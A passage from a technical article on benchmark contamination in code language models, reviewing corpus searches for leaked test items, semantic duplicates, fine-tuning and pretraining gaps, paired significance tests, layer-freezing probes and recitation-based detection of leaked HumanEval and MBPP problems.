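It's also unclear whether recall caused the difference. APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, and the ones whose solutions people post on GitHub are probably easier than average. In the leaked group, pass@2 is twice pass@1 and pass@3 is three times pass@1. With three attempts per problem, that happens only if the model never solved any problem more than once. A model that had memorised a solution would presumably have produced it more often. The 7B model also solved hardly more leaked problems than the 1B model, although one would expect a larger model to memorise more.

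If 45 of the 5,000 test problems leaked, they would raise the overall score by only about 0.03 percentage points (0.009 × 3.5, from the inflation formula).

### Why an earlier search found far more

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, had already searched what appear to be the same Python files, with very different results:

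| Search | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 3 of 164 (1.8%) | 4 of 974 (0.4%) |
| Riddell and colleagues | 31 of 164 (18.9%) | 104 of 500 (20.8%) |

Riddell and colleagues slid a window as long as the reference solution through every file, one character at a time. At each position they computed a surface similarity from the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They kept the 500 closest passages for each problem and rescored them with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' code. Dolos compares syntax trees, which represent the structure of a program without its variable names. They took the higher of the two similarities as the final score and counted a problem as seen if that score reached 100.

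File length explains part of the difference. A function copied into a long file has a low Jaccard similarity to the whole file. To pass Zhou and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, a copied solution must supply at least 70% of the file's distinct token pairs. The average Python file in StarCoderData is about 4,700 bytes, while many benchmark solutions are under 300 characters, so a search that compares whole files will miss nearly all copies of such solutions inside longer files.

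The results fit this explanation. Whole-file matching found leaks for QuixBugs programs and LeetCode solutions, which usually have a file to themselves. It found none among the 2,000 Concode items checked, even though Concode's methods come from GitHub projects. The ratios in LessLeak-Bench are therefore best read as minimums, especially for benchmarks made up of short functions.

The other part of the difference comes from looser matching. The appendix to the preprint by Riddell and colleagues gives an example match for each of the 17 MBPP problems with ten or more perfect matches. For one problem, the reference solution returns the last digit of a number, `n % 10`, but the match, `b << 1`, doubles one. At least three of the 17 matches do something different from the reference solution. Only four are identical to it apart from layout, and two of those are the obvious functions for the minimum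 and maximum of two numbers.

Neither study labelled function-sized matches by hand, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes. The right figure for a test-based score probably lies between the two figures. For exact match, the relevant figure is the share of reference answers that occur token for token in the pretraining data, which is almost certainly lower than 20.8%.

### Scores on the most and least similar problems

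Riddell and colleagues ranked the problems by their average similarity to the ten closest passages in each model's training data, then compared the top and bottom tenths. StarCoderBase is StarCoder before its extra training on Python. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on the Pile.

| Largest model of each family | MBPP: most similar | MBPP: least similar | HumanEval: most similar | HumanEval: least similar |
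|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 72% | 22% | 75% | 31% |
| Pythia | 40% | 8% | 56% | 0% |
| CodeGen-NL | 48% | 6% | 63% | 0% |

These gaps are large, even though a tenth of HumanEval is only 16 problems. But common code is also easier to write, so the gaps alone don't show that the models memorized anything.

StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in StarCoderData and 33.8% of the rest. To check whether this gap came from memorization or from the 104 problems being easier, the study also tested CodeGen-NL, which hadn't trained on StarCoderData. If they were easier, CodeGen-NL should have done better on them too, but it solved 11.5% of them and 21.7% of the rest.

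This is a good design, and anyone with two open corpora can copy it, but the MBPP numbers may contain an error. The paper counts only two problems with a perfect match in both corpora, while the preprint's appendix lists three that each had at least ten matches in both. Two is also fewer than the four or so expected by chance, which is odd because both corpora are collections of GitHub code. A mix-up in the problem numbering could produce figures like these.

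On HumanEval, the same comparison suggests, though from small numbers, that the matched problems were easier even for a model that hadn't trained on the matching code. CodeGen-NL solved 48.4% of the 31 problems with a match in StarCoderData and 6.8% of the others. Sixteen of the 31 also had a match in the Pile, so CodeGen-NL may have trained on the matching code. But the paper's counts imply that it solved at least three of the remaining 15 (20%), compared with at most nine of the 129 with a match in neither corpus (7%).

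### Training examples that pose the same task in other words

Both searches look for similar code. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked instead for semantic duplicates, training examples that pose the same task as a test item, or a more general one, in different words or code. In one of their examples, the MBPP solution flattens a nested list with a stack, and the training example does it with recursion.

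The search covered 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data. A language model turned every passage and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, a second language model judged up to 100 of the closest passages from each dataset, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs that the second model had flagged.

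Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. The filters developers normally use removed very few of these duplicates. Together, all the methods tested caught 11% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But judging 100 pairs per problem creates many chances for a false alarm. In a check against 190 hand-labelled items, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Even if the recheck cut that rate to 1%, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 unrelated pairs. The MBPP result is still convincing, since about 90% of the problems had a duplicate as their closest match. For Codeforces, only 28% did, and the true share of problems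 with duplicates could be well below 76%.

### What training on semantic duplicates did

The same study then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the MBPP problems and tested it on both halves. The semantic duplicates were reworded problems with new Python solutions. HumanEval served as a control to check whether any gain was specific to MBPP.

| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | HumanEval |
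|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% (both halves) | 46.4% (both halves) | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar passages that aren't duplicates | no seen half | 48.8% (both halves) | 53.1% |

Exact copies raised the score by 17 points on the seen half and by only 2 on the unseen half, which is the pattern memorisation should produce. Semantic duplicates raised it by 9 points on the seen half and 7 on the unseen half. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

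The paper calls a gain shallow if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The code result doesn't fit that definition, because semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the HumanEval score by 12 points. The model seems to have learned something about writing short Python functions. The evidence for shallow gains comes mainly from MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. Both kinds of duplicate added about 20 points there on seen and unseen items, while the score on a related benchmark stayed flat. But that benchmark was a weak control, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it.

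In a further experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic number of duplicates. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, so they put four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into a set of 10,000 examples. Scores on the other 125 mysteries rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. This rate of duplication may be realistic for simple Python exercises, which are common in training data, but it isn't for these mysteries. The search found none in Olmo 3's data, while their duplicates made up 5% of the experiment's training set.

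Semantic duplicates matter less for an exact-match score than they do here, because they rarely contain the reference string. But they complicate the comparison of duplicated and clean items. If training on copies of some items also improves results on the others, the clean score is inflated too, and subtracting it from the duplicated score understates the total effect of the copies.

### A match shows opportunity, not recall

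Finding a test item in the corpus shows that the model could have learned the answer from it, but not that it did. Riddell and colleagues describe an MBPP problem that asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) + .... StarCoderData contains at least ten close matches to the reference solution, including one with the same function name and code. StarCoderBase still got the problem wrong because it added up every number below n. In another problem, the answer is `N - 1`, which is so common that seeing it many times may not have helped the model connect it with the question. Of the 45 APPS test problems that may have leaked, the 7B model failed 39 in all three attempts.

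Finding nothing is also weak evidence that the benchmark didn't leak, because most searches cover only part of the training data. For a repair benchmark, it matters if the search leaves out commits. StarCoderData includes 64 GB of them, and each can show the code before and after a change, which are the input and answer of a repair task. Zhou and colleagues searched the ordinary code files and found only two of 483 bugs from Defects4J, but the fixes could still be in the commits.

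A corpus search is therefore most useful for separating test items the model may have seen from those it probably hasn't. To find out whether the model recalls the first group, evaluators need to look at its outputs, starting with what the base model could produce before fine-tuning.

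## What the gap between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model shows

The weights of many base models are public, so anyone can score the base model on the test items before fine-tuning it. If the base model already gets 60% right and the fine-tuned model gets 65%, duplicates in the fine-tuning data are unlikely to be the main reason for the 65%.

### Three gaps with different meanings

The fine-tuning gain is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's score on the same items. The pretraining gain compares two fine-tuned models of the same architecture, one that started from pretrained weights and one that started from random weights. What I will call the exposure effect (not a standard term) compares two fine-tuned models whose pretraining differed only in whether the corpus contained the test items. With E for the score:

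$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fine-tuning gain} &= E(\text{pretrained, fine-tuned}) - E(\text{pretrained only})\\
\text{pretraining gain} &= E(\text{pretrained, fine-tuned}) - E(\text{random start, fine-tuned})\\
\text{exposure effect} &= E(\text{pretrained with test items, fine-tuned}) - E(\text{pretrained without them, fine-tuned})
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a base model scores 40%, its fine-tuned version 60%, and the same architecture fine-tuned from random weights 55%. Fine-tuning the base model adds 20 points, and starting from pretrained rather than random weights adds 5. These gains don't add up to 60 because pretraining and fine-tuning can teach the same things. Pretraining leakage could account for more than 5 points, since the pretrained model may have memorized some answers that the model trained from random weights learned to derive.

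| Comparison | A small gap fits | A large gap fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning gain, at a high final score | pretraining leakage, existing skill, an easy task, a ceiling | learning the task or its answer format, duplicates in the fine-tuning data |
| Pretraining gain | fine-tuning data that suffice for most of the score, through learning or copying | general skill from pretraining, pretraining leakage, too few fine-tuning examples |
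| Exposure effect | a leak that made little difference, or whose effect fine-tuning has hidden | pretraining leakage, or related code that entered the corpus along with the test items |

Only the exposure effect comes close to isolating pretraining leakage, and measuring it requires pretraining a model twice. Most people will have to use the fine-tuning gain, which takes one extra run over the test set.

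### Giving the base model a fair test

A base model has learned to continue text, not to answer in the benchmark's format. Given a Java method to translate, it may write a correct C# method and then add a usage example and another method. That output scores 0 on exact match. After fine-tuning, the model may write the same method and stop, so its score rises even though it has learned nothing new about C#.

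The usual remedy is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the test input. These should come from the training split, and none should match a test item, because the base model can copy from its prompt. Choosing the training examples most similar to each test item would make the base model act much like the nearest-neighbour copier. It is better to draw one random set, use it for every item, and repeat with a few other sets to see how much the score depends on the examples.

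Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, adjusted their prompts until their base models came close to published scores. They also used a parser designed for mathematical answers, since formatting can change a base model's measured score considerably. For code, one can count how many outputs contain the reference answer anywhere. If exact match is 12% but 40% of the outputs contain the reference answer, up to 28 points of a later gain could come from learning when to stop.

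Few-shot prompting doesn't suit every model. CodeBERT, for instance, is an encoder, so it turns code into internal representations and doesn't generate answers. Small generative models such as CodeT5 may not be able to use examples in a prompt. For both kinds of model, a version fine-tuned on a few hundred clean examples is a reasonable substitute for the base model.

### When the base model has practised the task

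A base model can also score well because its developers trained it on the kind of task used in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and distinguish it from training on the test items. For example, a developer may add instructions with answers to the pretraining data, or choose the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

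They scored 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. To compare newer models with older ones that had used the same amount of computation, they fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c_e is the point where scores start to rise above the chance level r, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

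Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models in the same way, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some rose more than ten points from chance level.

Leaked test items are probably not the main reason for the newer models' original lead. If they were, fine-tuning on other questions shouldn't have let the older models catch up. Results on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, also suggest that the lead came from practice. Newer models had no clear advantage in these benchmarks' original format, but they gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as MMLU-style multiple choice.

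The same adjustment could help with code models. Suppose one base model scores 30% on a repair benchmark and another scores 50%, but both reach 62% after identical fine-tuning. The 20-point lead probably came from practice with the task or its format. If the second model still leads by 10 points after fine-tuning, it may be more capable or may have seen the test items, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

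### Comparing the gain on duplicated and clean items

The fine-tuning gain becomes more useful when one calculates it separately for the duplicated and clean subsets, as in these two invented cases:

| | Duplicated, base | Duplicated, fine-tuned | Clean, base | Clean, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 62% | 65% | 18% | 21% |
| Model F | 20% | 70% | 18% | 24% |

Rescoring only the fine-tuned models would make the two cases look almost the same, with a gap between the subsets of 44 points for Model P and 46 for Model F. The base scores show that the gaps arose at different stages. We can measure this by subtracting one gain from the other:

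$$D = (E^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{dup}} - E^{\text{base}}_{\text{dup}}) - (E^{\text{tuned}}_{\text{clean}} - E^{\text{base}}_{\text{clean}})$$

For Model P, D is 3 − 3 = 0. For Model F, it is 50 − 6 = 44 points.

Model P already had its 44-point gap before fine-tuning, so the gap probably comes from pretraining leakage or from the difficulty of the items. Both are plausible, because widely copied code is more likely to be in the pretraining corpus and may also be easier to write. Comparing items of similar length, searching the corpus, and testing a model that is too old to have seen the benchmark can all help separate the two explanations.

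Model F's results suggest that duplicates in the fine-tuning data raised its score. The base model did about equally well on both subsets, so the duplicated items weren't much easier for it. Rescoring alone can't rule out a difference in difficulty. But the duplicated items may come from the same projects as much of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning would then teach the model those projects' naming habits, which would raise its score on the duplicated items even without the duplicates.

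Very low and very high base scores make D hard to interpret. If the base model gets 1% on both subsets, we can infer almost nothing about difficulty from the equal scores, since the model fails nearly everything. If it gets 95% on the duplicated subset, fine-tuning can add at most 5 points there, however many answers the fine-tuned model copies.

### Giving each model half of the duplicates

D still compares two different sets of items, whereas *LeakScale* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) compares each item with itself. (This Singh is not one of the Singh and colleagues cited earlier.) In each of its 2,048 tasks, the model fills in the one missing value in a SQL query or a Python function by choosing from four options. Only a made-up registry determines which option is right, so a model that hasn't seen the registry entry can only guess.

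For each base model and language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. One adapter saw the right values for half of the tasks, and the other saw them for the remaining half. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter that had seen its answer and one from an adapter that hadn't. The effect is the average difference over n tasks:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^{\text{seen}} - Y_i^{\text{unseen}}\right)$$

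| Model | SQL, unseen | SQL, seen | Python, unseen | Python, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.8% | 28.1% | 24.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.0% | 35.7% | 25.0% | 29.2% |

The effects range from 3.2 to 10.7 points and were almost as large when Singh paraphrased the tasks. Both scores come from adapted models, so the general effects of fine-tuning, such as learning the answer format, largely cancel out, whereas a comparison with the base model would include them.

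The sizes are weak evidence about ordinary leaks because each answer occurred 64 times in the training data, the model only had to choose among four values, and the results depend on settings such as how strongly the adapter acts on the model. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half, so the confidence intervals don't include differences between training runs.

But anyone who can fine-tune a model twice can use the same design. Suppose 200 test items have duplicates in the fine-tuning data. The base model is fine-tuned once without the duplicates of 100 of these items, and then fine-tuned again from scratch without the duplicates of the other 100. Each item then has one score with its duplicates in the training data and one without. The two training sets are about the same size, so this also avoids the loss of data that comes from removing all the duplicates. Test items that share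 a duplicate should go in the same half.

### A paired test, and several training runs

When two models answer the same items, the items that both get right or both get wrong can't show which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only those on which the models disagree. If b is the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the test statistic and the odds ratio are:

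$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}, \qquad \text{OR} = \frac{b}{c}$$

If the models were equally good, a χ² above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact binomial test is safer.

Model P's rise from 62% to 65% on 100 duplicated items could mean that fine-tuning added three correct answers and lost none, or that it added 20 and lost 17. Neither change is statistically significant. In the second case, though, nearly a third of the fine-tuned model's correct answers are new, and some of those could come from duplicates even though the total barely changed.

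Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2022), in *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*, provide a real example, this time for the pretraining gain. They fine-tuned the small version of T5 on about 134,000 code-review examples, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights. In one task, the model receives a Java method and a reviewer's comment and has to write the revised method. The pretrained model matched the reference on 2,363 of about 16,780 test items and the random-start model on 2,024. From these totals and the odds ratio of 1.85 in the paper, we can work out roughly how many items fall in each group:

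| | Random start right | Random start wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained right | 1,625 | 738 |
| Pretrained wrong | 399 | 14,018 |

The χ² is about 101, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to which items happened to be in the test set. Over all items, the odds of a correct prediction are about 20% higher with pretraining. Tufano and colleagues describe the odds ratio as 85% higher odds, but that ratio comes only from the 1,137 items on which the models disagree.

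The 738 items that only the pretrained model got right are a good place to look for pretraining leakage. If leakage helped, these items should appear in the pretraining corpus more often than the 399 that only the random-start model got right.

Like the ordinary margin of error, McNemar's test understates the uncertainty when the test set contains near-copies. It also compares only two particular trained models, and another fine-tuning run with a different random seed (which sets, among other things, the order of the examples) may score differently. In one of the experiments by Hernández López and colleagues described below, ten runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.2 BLEU points. With that much variation, single runs of two equally good models could easily differ by two points. It is therefore worth running several seeds per model, especially when the gap is small.

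### How much pretraining usually adds

Tufano and colleagues compared the two starting points on three tasks:

| Task | Random start | Pretrained | Pretraining gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method and comment to revised method | 12.06% | 14.08% | +2.0 |
| Method to revised method | 5.1% | 4.5% | −0.7 |
| Method to reviewer's comment | 1.93% | 2.12% | +0.2 |

On the task with the highest scores, the randomly initialized model got 86% as many items right as the pretrained one, so the fine-tuning data were enough for most of the score. We can't tell from this comparison whether the model learned from those data or copied them. The researchers had removed examples that shared the same submitted method, so exact copies of the code can't explain much of the score, but near-duplicates could have remained.

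Pretraining lowered the score on the second task. Tufano and colleagues suggest that pretraining that also covered technical English didn't help because the task involves only code. That can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining did help on this task when they fine-tuned the same pretrained model on an older dataset of only about 13,500 examples. On the older dataset, it also raised the score on the task with a reviewer's comment from 15.5% to 29.7%.

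The amount of fine-tuning data probably matters a lot, although the older dataset also has shorter and easier methods. Pretraining should therefore help a lot when there are few fine-tuning examples, so a large gain isn't by itself a sign of leakage. Leakage could still contribute, because the pretraining corpus included half a million Java methods from CodeSearchNet, a collection of code from GitHub, and the paper describes no check for overlap with the test sets.

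The 2021 code-completion experiments by Ciniselli and colleagues give an idea of the gain without such overlap. Before pretraining T5, the team removed 23,977 methods from its pretraining data that also occurred in its fine-tuning datasets. Pretraining still raised exact match from 54.1% to 56.2% overall, with gains ranging from 1.0 point for the ends of lines in Android apps to 4.7 points for whole blocks. Some near-copies may have remained, but a gain of about two points, like the one Tufano and colleagues found on their main task, evidently doesn't require leaked test items.

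### Pretraining with and without the test items

To measure the exposure effect, Hernández López and colleagues pretrained their own models. They first used Allamanis's duplicate finder to compare five fine-tuning datasets with CodeSearchNet. The overlap was 22.8% for CodeTrans (Java-to-C# translation), 15.0% for Python-150 (Python functions with descriptions), 13.8% for TL-CodeSum (Java methods with descriptions) and below 5% for the other two datasets. The test splits had nearly the same overlap.

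They then built two pretraining sets of about 129,000 Java and Python snippets each, sharing 100,000. The "leaky" set also contained the 29,000 CodeSearchNet snippets that overlapped with the three datasets, while the "non-leaky" set had 29,000 other snippets. They pretrained models on each set, using the CodeT5 architecture for translation and summaries and the UniXcoder architecture for code search. After removing duplicates within the fine-tuning datasets, they fine-tuned each model with ten seeds and scored it on the test items that were in the leaky set.

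The table gives the leaky model's lead, with Cohen's d (the lead divided by the typical spread between seeds) in brackets. The scores are BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, except for code search, which uses mean reciprocal rank. This is 100 if the right snippet always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# (CodeTrans) | 0.14 (0.15) | 0.96 (1.08) | 11.25 (10.63) |
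| Describing Python (Python-150) | 0.17 (0.62) | 0.86 (4.42) | 1.19 (8.33) |
| Describing Java (TL-CodeSum) | 1.25 (2.94) | 0.75 (3.85) | 0.95 (6.00) |
| Code search (Python-150) | 0.73 (1.89) | 1.22 (3.48) | 1.21 (3.01) |

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. With this method, the leaky model's lead was small and statistically significant only for TL-CodeSum and code search. LoRA and prefix tuning leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA trains small additional matrices, while prefix tuning trains vectors placed in front of the input to each layer. With these two methods, the lead was significant on every task. Hernández López and colleagues suggest that changing all the weights disturbs what the model memorised in pretraining, while the lighter methods preserve it.

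A large d doesn't necessarily mean a large lead. On TL-CodeSum, d doubled from full fine-tuning to prefix tuning because the scores varied less between seeds, while the lead fell from 1.25 to 0.95 points. These leads also apply only to the overlapping items, which make up 13.6% of the TL-CodeSum test set, so a lead of 1.25 points on them comes to 0.17 points over the whole set.

The 11.25-point lead on CodeTrans stands out, but it can't come from recalled answers. The pretraining sets contained only Java and Python, so the leaky model had seen the Java inputs but not the C# answers. It was probably more familiar with the names and style of the projects in CodeTrans, and this familiarity may matter more when the original weights stay fixed.

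The other leads could also partly reflect such familiarity. The 29,000 extra snippets matched the fine-tuning datasets as a whole, so most of them resembled training examples, not test items. A leaky model could therefore also have done better on unseen test items from the same projects. On TL-CodeSum, however, at least one answer looks like recall, because the leaky model reproduced a description almost word for word, including advice on when subclasses should override the method, which would be hard to infer from the code.

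It is hard to say how much exact match would have changed. The effect could be larger than on BLEU, since a memorised answer can turn a near miss into an exact match while raising BLEU only slightly. The experiment also used small encoder and encoder-decoder models, not the decoder-only models that dominate code generation today. The overlapping snippets made up 22% of the leaky pretraining set, and the models went through that set 20 times. A benchmark would usually get far less exposure in a real corpus, though larger models also tend to memorise more.

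### Freezing layers to test published models

Hernández López and colleagues also devised a test for models whose pretraining is too expensive to repeat. They freeze some of the model's layers (UniXcoder, for example, has 12), leaving those layers' weights unchanged during fine-tuning. Freezing more layers lowers the score because less of the model can adapt to the task. If the model memorized some test items during pretraining, its score on those should fall more slowly than its score on the rest.

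They tried this first on their own two code-search models, freezing between 1 and 11 layers. The table gives the average change in score for each additional frozen layer:

| | Items in the leaky pretraining set | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky model | −0.25 | −0.41 |
| Non-leaky model | −0.37 | −0.38 |

As predicted, the leaky model's score fell more slowly on the items it had seen, while the non-leaky model's score fell at about the same rate on both groups of items. Since the two models behaved similarly on the other items, the difference probably comes from exposure to the particular items and not from general familiarity with the projects.

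They then applied the test to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, all pretrained on CodeSearchNet. For each model, they measured how consistently the gap between the two groups of items widened as they froze more layers. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the gap widens at every step, was 0.67 for CodeBERT, 0.80 for GraphCodeBERT and 0.91 for UniXcoder. For their own models, it had been 0.85 with the leak and 0.16 without it.

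This is good evidence that pretraining overlap affects the three published models, but we can't tell by how much, because even a gap that widens by a tiny amount at every step has a correlation of 1. The researchers checked the method on only one pair of models and one task. Anyone who uses it should also report the size of the gap and, if possible, run the same test on a similar model that hasn't seen the items.

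### Whether fine-tuning hides the leak or brings it out

Full fine-tuning also weakened the effect of leaked items in a larger set of experiments on code. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, pretrained small RoBERTa and GPT-2 models with and without test items, then fine-tuned them on up to 100,000 examples. The leak made no significant difference to the fine-tuned models, even when the pretraining data contained each input together with its answer. Without fine-tuning, however, leaked items raised GPT-2's code generation scores by 14% to 85% on CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores very common sequences. The leak also had an effect when fine-tuning used only a small amount of data.

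These percentages are relative to scores that may have been low, and a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. But the results agree with Hernández López and colleagues' finding that a leak tends to have less effect the more fine-tuning changes the model.

Kocyigit and Yildirim found the opposite. They trained four base models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion of these tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, the set of short Python problems. After this training, the contaminated and clean versions scored almost the same. They then fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' training splits, which contained no test items. After fine-tuning, the contaminated version led by more than 2 points in nearly every case, and by about 4 in one.

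A base model can therefore show no sign of leakage and still hold leaked information that fine-tuning brings out. This makes a large gain from fine-tuning weaker evidence of duplicates in the fine-tuning data, because part of the gain can come from pretraining leakage. Even so, a lead of 2 to 4 points is much too small to explain a gain like Model F's 50 points. The confidence intervals leave out differences between training runs, which could matter for a lead this small.

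It isn't clear why the two sets of experiments disagree. Yang and colleagues used much smaller models and, in most of their tasks, tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while MBPP's training split has only a few hundred. The amount of fine-tuning could explain why the leak still showed in Kocyigit and Yildirim's models, since in GPT-2 it also showed after small-scale fine-tuning and tended to disappear only at large scale. But it doesn't explain why the contaminated models' lead grew, because in GPT-2 the leak's effect was largest before any fine-tuning.

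The gain from fine-tuning can also depend on how many copies of the test set leaked into the pretraining data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models pretrained with different numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. With fewer than ten copies, fine-tuning on the benchmark's training split improved the test loss, which is lower when the model assigns the reference answers a higher probability. With ten copies, fine-tuning made no difference, and with more than ten it worsened the loss. A small or negative gain from fine-tuning can therefore be a sign of heavy leakage in pretraining. However, these results are for test loss rather than exact match, and overfitting to the training split could also lower a model's score.

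Further training makes models forget leaked items, but not always completely. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), the effect of leaked benchmark questions shrank greatly over later training but remained significant for questions that had appeared 144 times. It was also significant for the questions repeated least, but not for those in between. According to the paper, this pattern probably arose because the groups of questions differed in ways unrelated to the leak.

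In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen measured forgetting more directly. They tested the CodeGen models, which Salesforce trained first on the Pile, then on code in several languages, then on Python alone. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly.

| Model size | After the Pile | After several languages | After Python |
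|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 29.5% | 24.8% | 14.9% |
| 2 billion | 57.5% | 31.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 billion | 70.8% | 41.4% | 17.5% |
| 16 billion | 77.9% | 35.1% | 22.3% |

Another model trained on the Pile could already reproduce these passages, so the percentages are much higher than they would be for typical text. The decline is still informative. After two further stages of training, the largest model could no longer reproduce most of the passages it once could, but it could still reproduce more than a fifth of all the passages tested.

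Recall of Python code went the other way. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it rose from 7.7% after the Pile to 20.4% and then 30.3%. Part of this rise occurred because Al-Kaswan and colleagues kept only code samples that the final version of this model could complete when given a longer prompt. But the 16-billion-parameter model, which they hadn't used to choose the samples, also improved with the Python training, from 29.7% to 47.1%. Further training on similar code probably reinforces some of what the model has memorized and adds to it, while training on different material lets the model forget.

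A base model may be able to reproduce a test item even when the model fine-tuned from it can't, so it makes sense to check both for recited benchmark text, starting with the base model.

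## Detecting leakage when the training data are not published

Without the training data, outsiders have to infer leakage from what a model outputs and from the probabilities it assigns to text. The most convincing evidence is recitation, where a model outputs a test item that was not in its input. Probabilities are weaker evidence, because a model may assign high probability to predictable text that was not in its training data.

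### Letting the model write past its answer

After answering the question in a few-shot prompt, a base model will usually carry on with another one in the same format. Evaluators normally cut this part off. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, kept it and checked whether the extra questions came from the benchmark:

1. Give the base model an ordinary few-shot prompt that ends with one test question.
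2. Turn off the stop signals, so that the model keeps writing until it reaches a fixed output limit.
3. Compare every question it writes with the test set, leaving out the question and examples in the input.
4. Count the share of test items that the model reproduced at least once.

They tried this on 20 benchmarks with four base models from Chinese companies. In one output, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four problems in order, each with its description and reference solution. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original text of the first of these four.

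Chance can't explain such a match. If a model that had never seen a 200-token problem predicted each token correctly 95% of the time, it would reproduce the whole text about once in 28,500 attempts. Reproducing problems in their original order also suggests that the training data contained a copy of the test file, not just scattered solutions.

Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model's output contained the complete question and the complete reference answer. They ignored differences in case and whitespace but accepted no paraphrases, renamed variables or alternative solutions. By this rule, ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1% and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%.

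The strict rule suits an exact-match benchmark, where the question is whether the model has memorized the reference string. The rule makes a large difference for some models. DeepSeek's model recited the full description of 22.0% of the HumanEval problems, but it recited both the description and the reference solution for only 9.1%.

Even a strict match can be a false alarm if the test items resemble each other. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it, including the two that recited almost nothing from most other benchmarks. A code-review dataset with several versions of the same method could produce the same effect. It is best to discount matches that closely resemble something in the input, as well as matches on very short items such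 as one-line getters.

Asking the model to complete a test item from its first half is a weaker test of leakage, because the model may be able to infer the rest without having seen it. This is especially true for code, where a function's opening lines often determine much of what follows.

### When the model recites nothing

A model that recites no test problems may still have trained on them, and a short output limit can be enough to hide the leak. Qin and colleagues let the models write up to 256 tokens per question on MBPP and 1,024 on MBPP+, which reuses MBPP's problems with more tests. ERNIE recited the descriptions of 25.4% of the problems in MBPP and 44.7% of those in MBPP+, probably in part because the longer limit gave it room to recite more of them.

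A model can also learn from an item without being able to reproduce it exactly. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on a set that included a problem asking for the first digit of a factorial. The model got the problem wrong before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it wrote a solution very close to the reference, but named a variable `fac` instead of `fact` and added a check for negative numbers. Neither exact match nor the strict recitation rule would count this output, although the model had certainly seen the answer.

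Probing a model from outside can't prove that its training data and the benchmark don't overlap. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) therefore recommends letting researchers enter "unknown" when they report contamination for closed models.

### The Anti-Hack score

Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's score with every recited item marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. If p is the share of items that the model recited and E_clean is its score on the others, then

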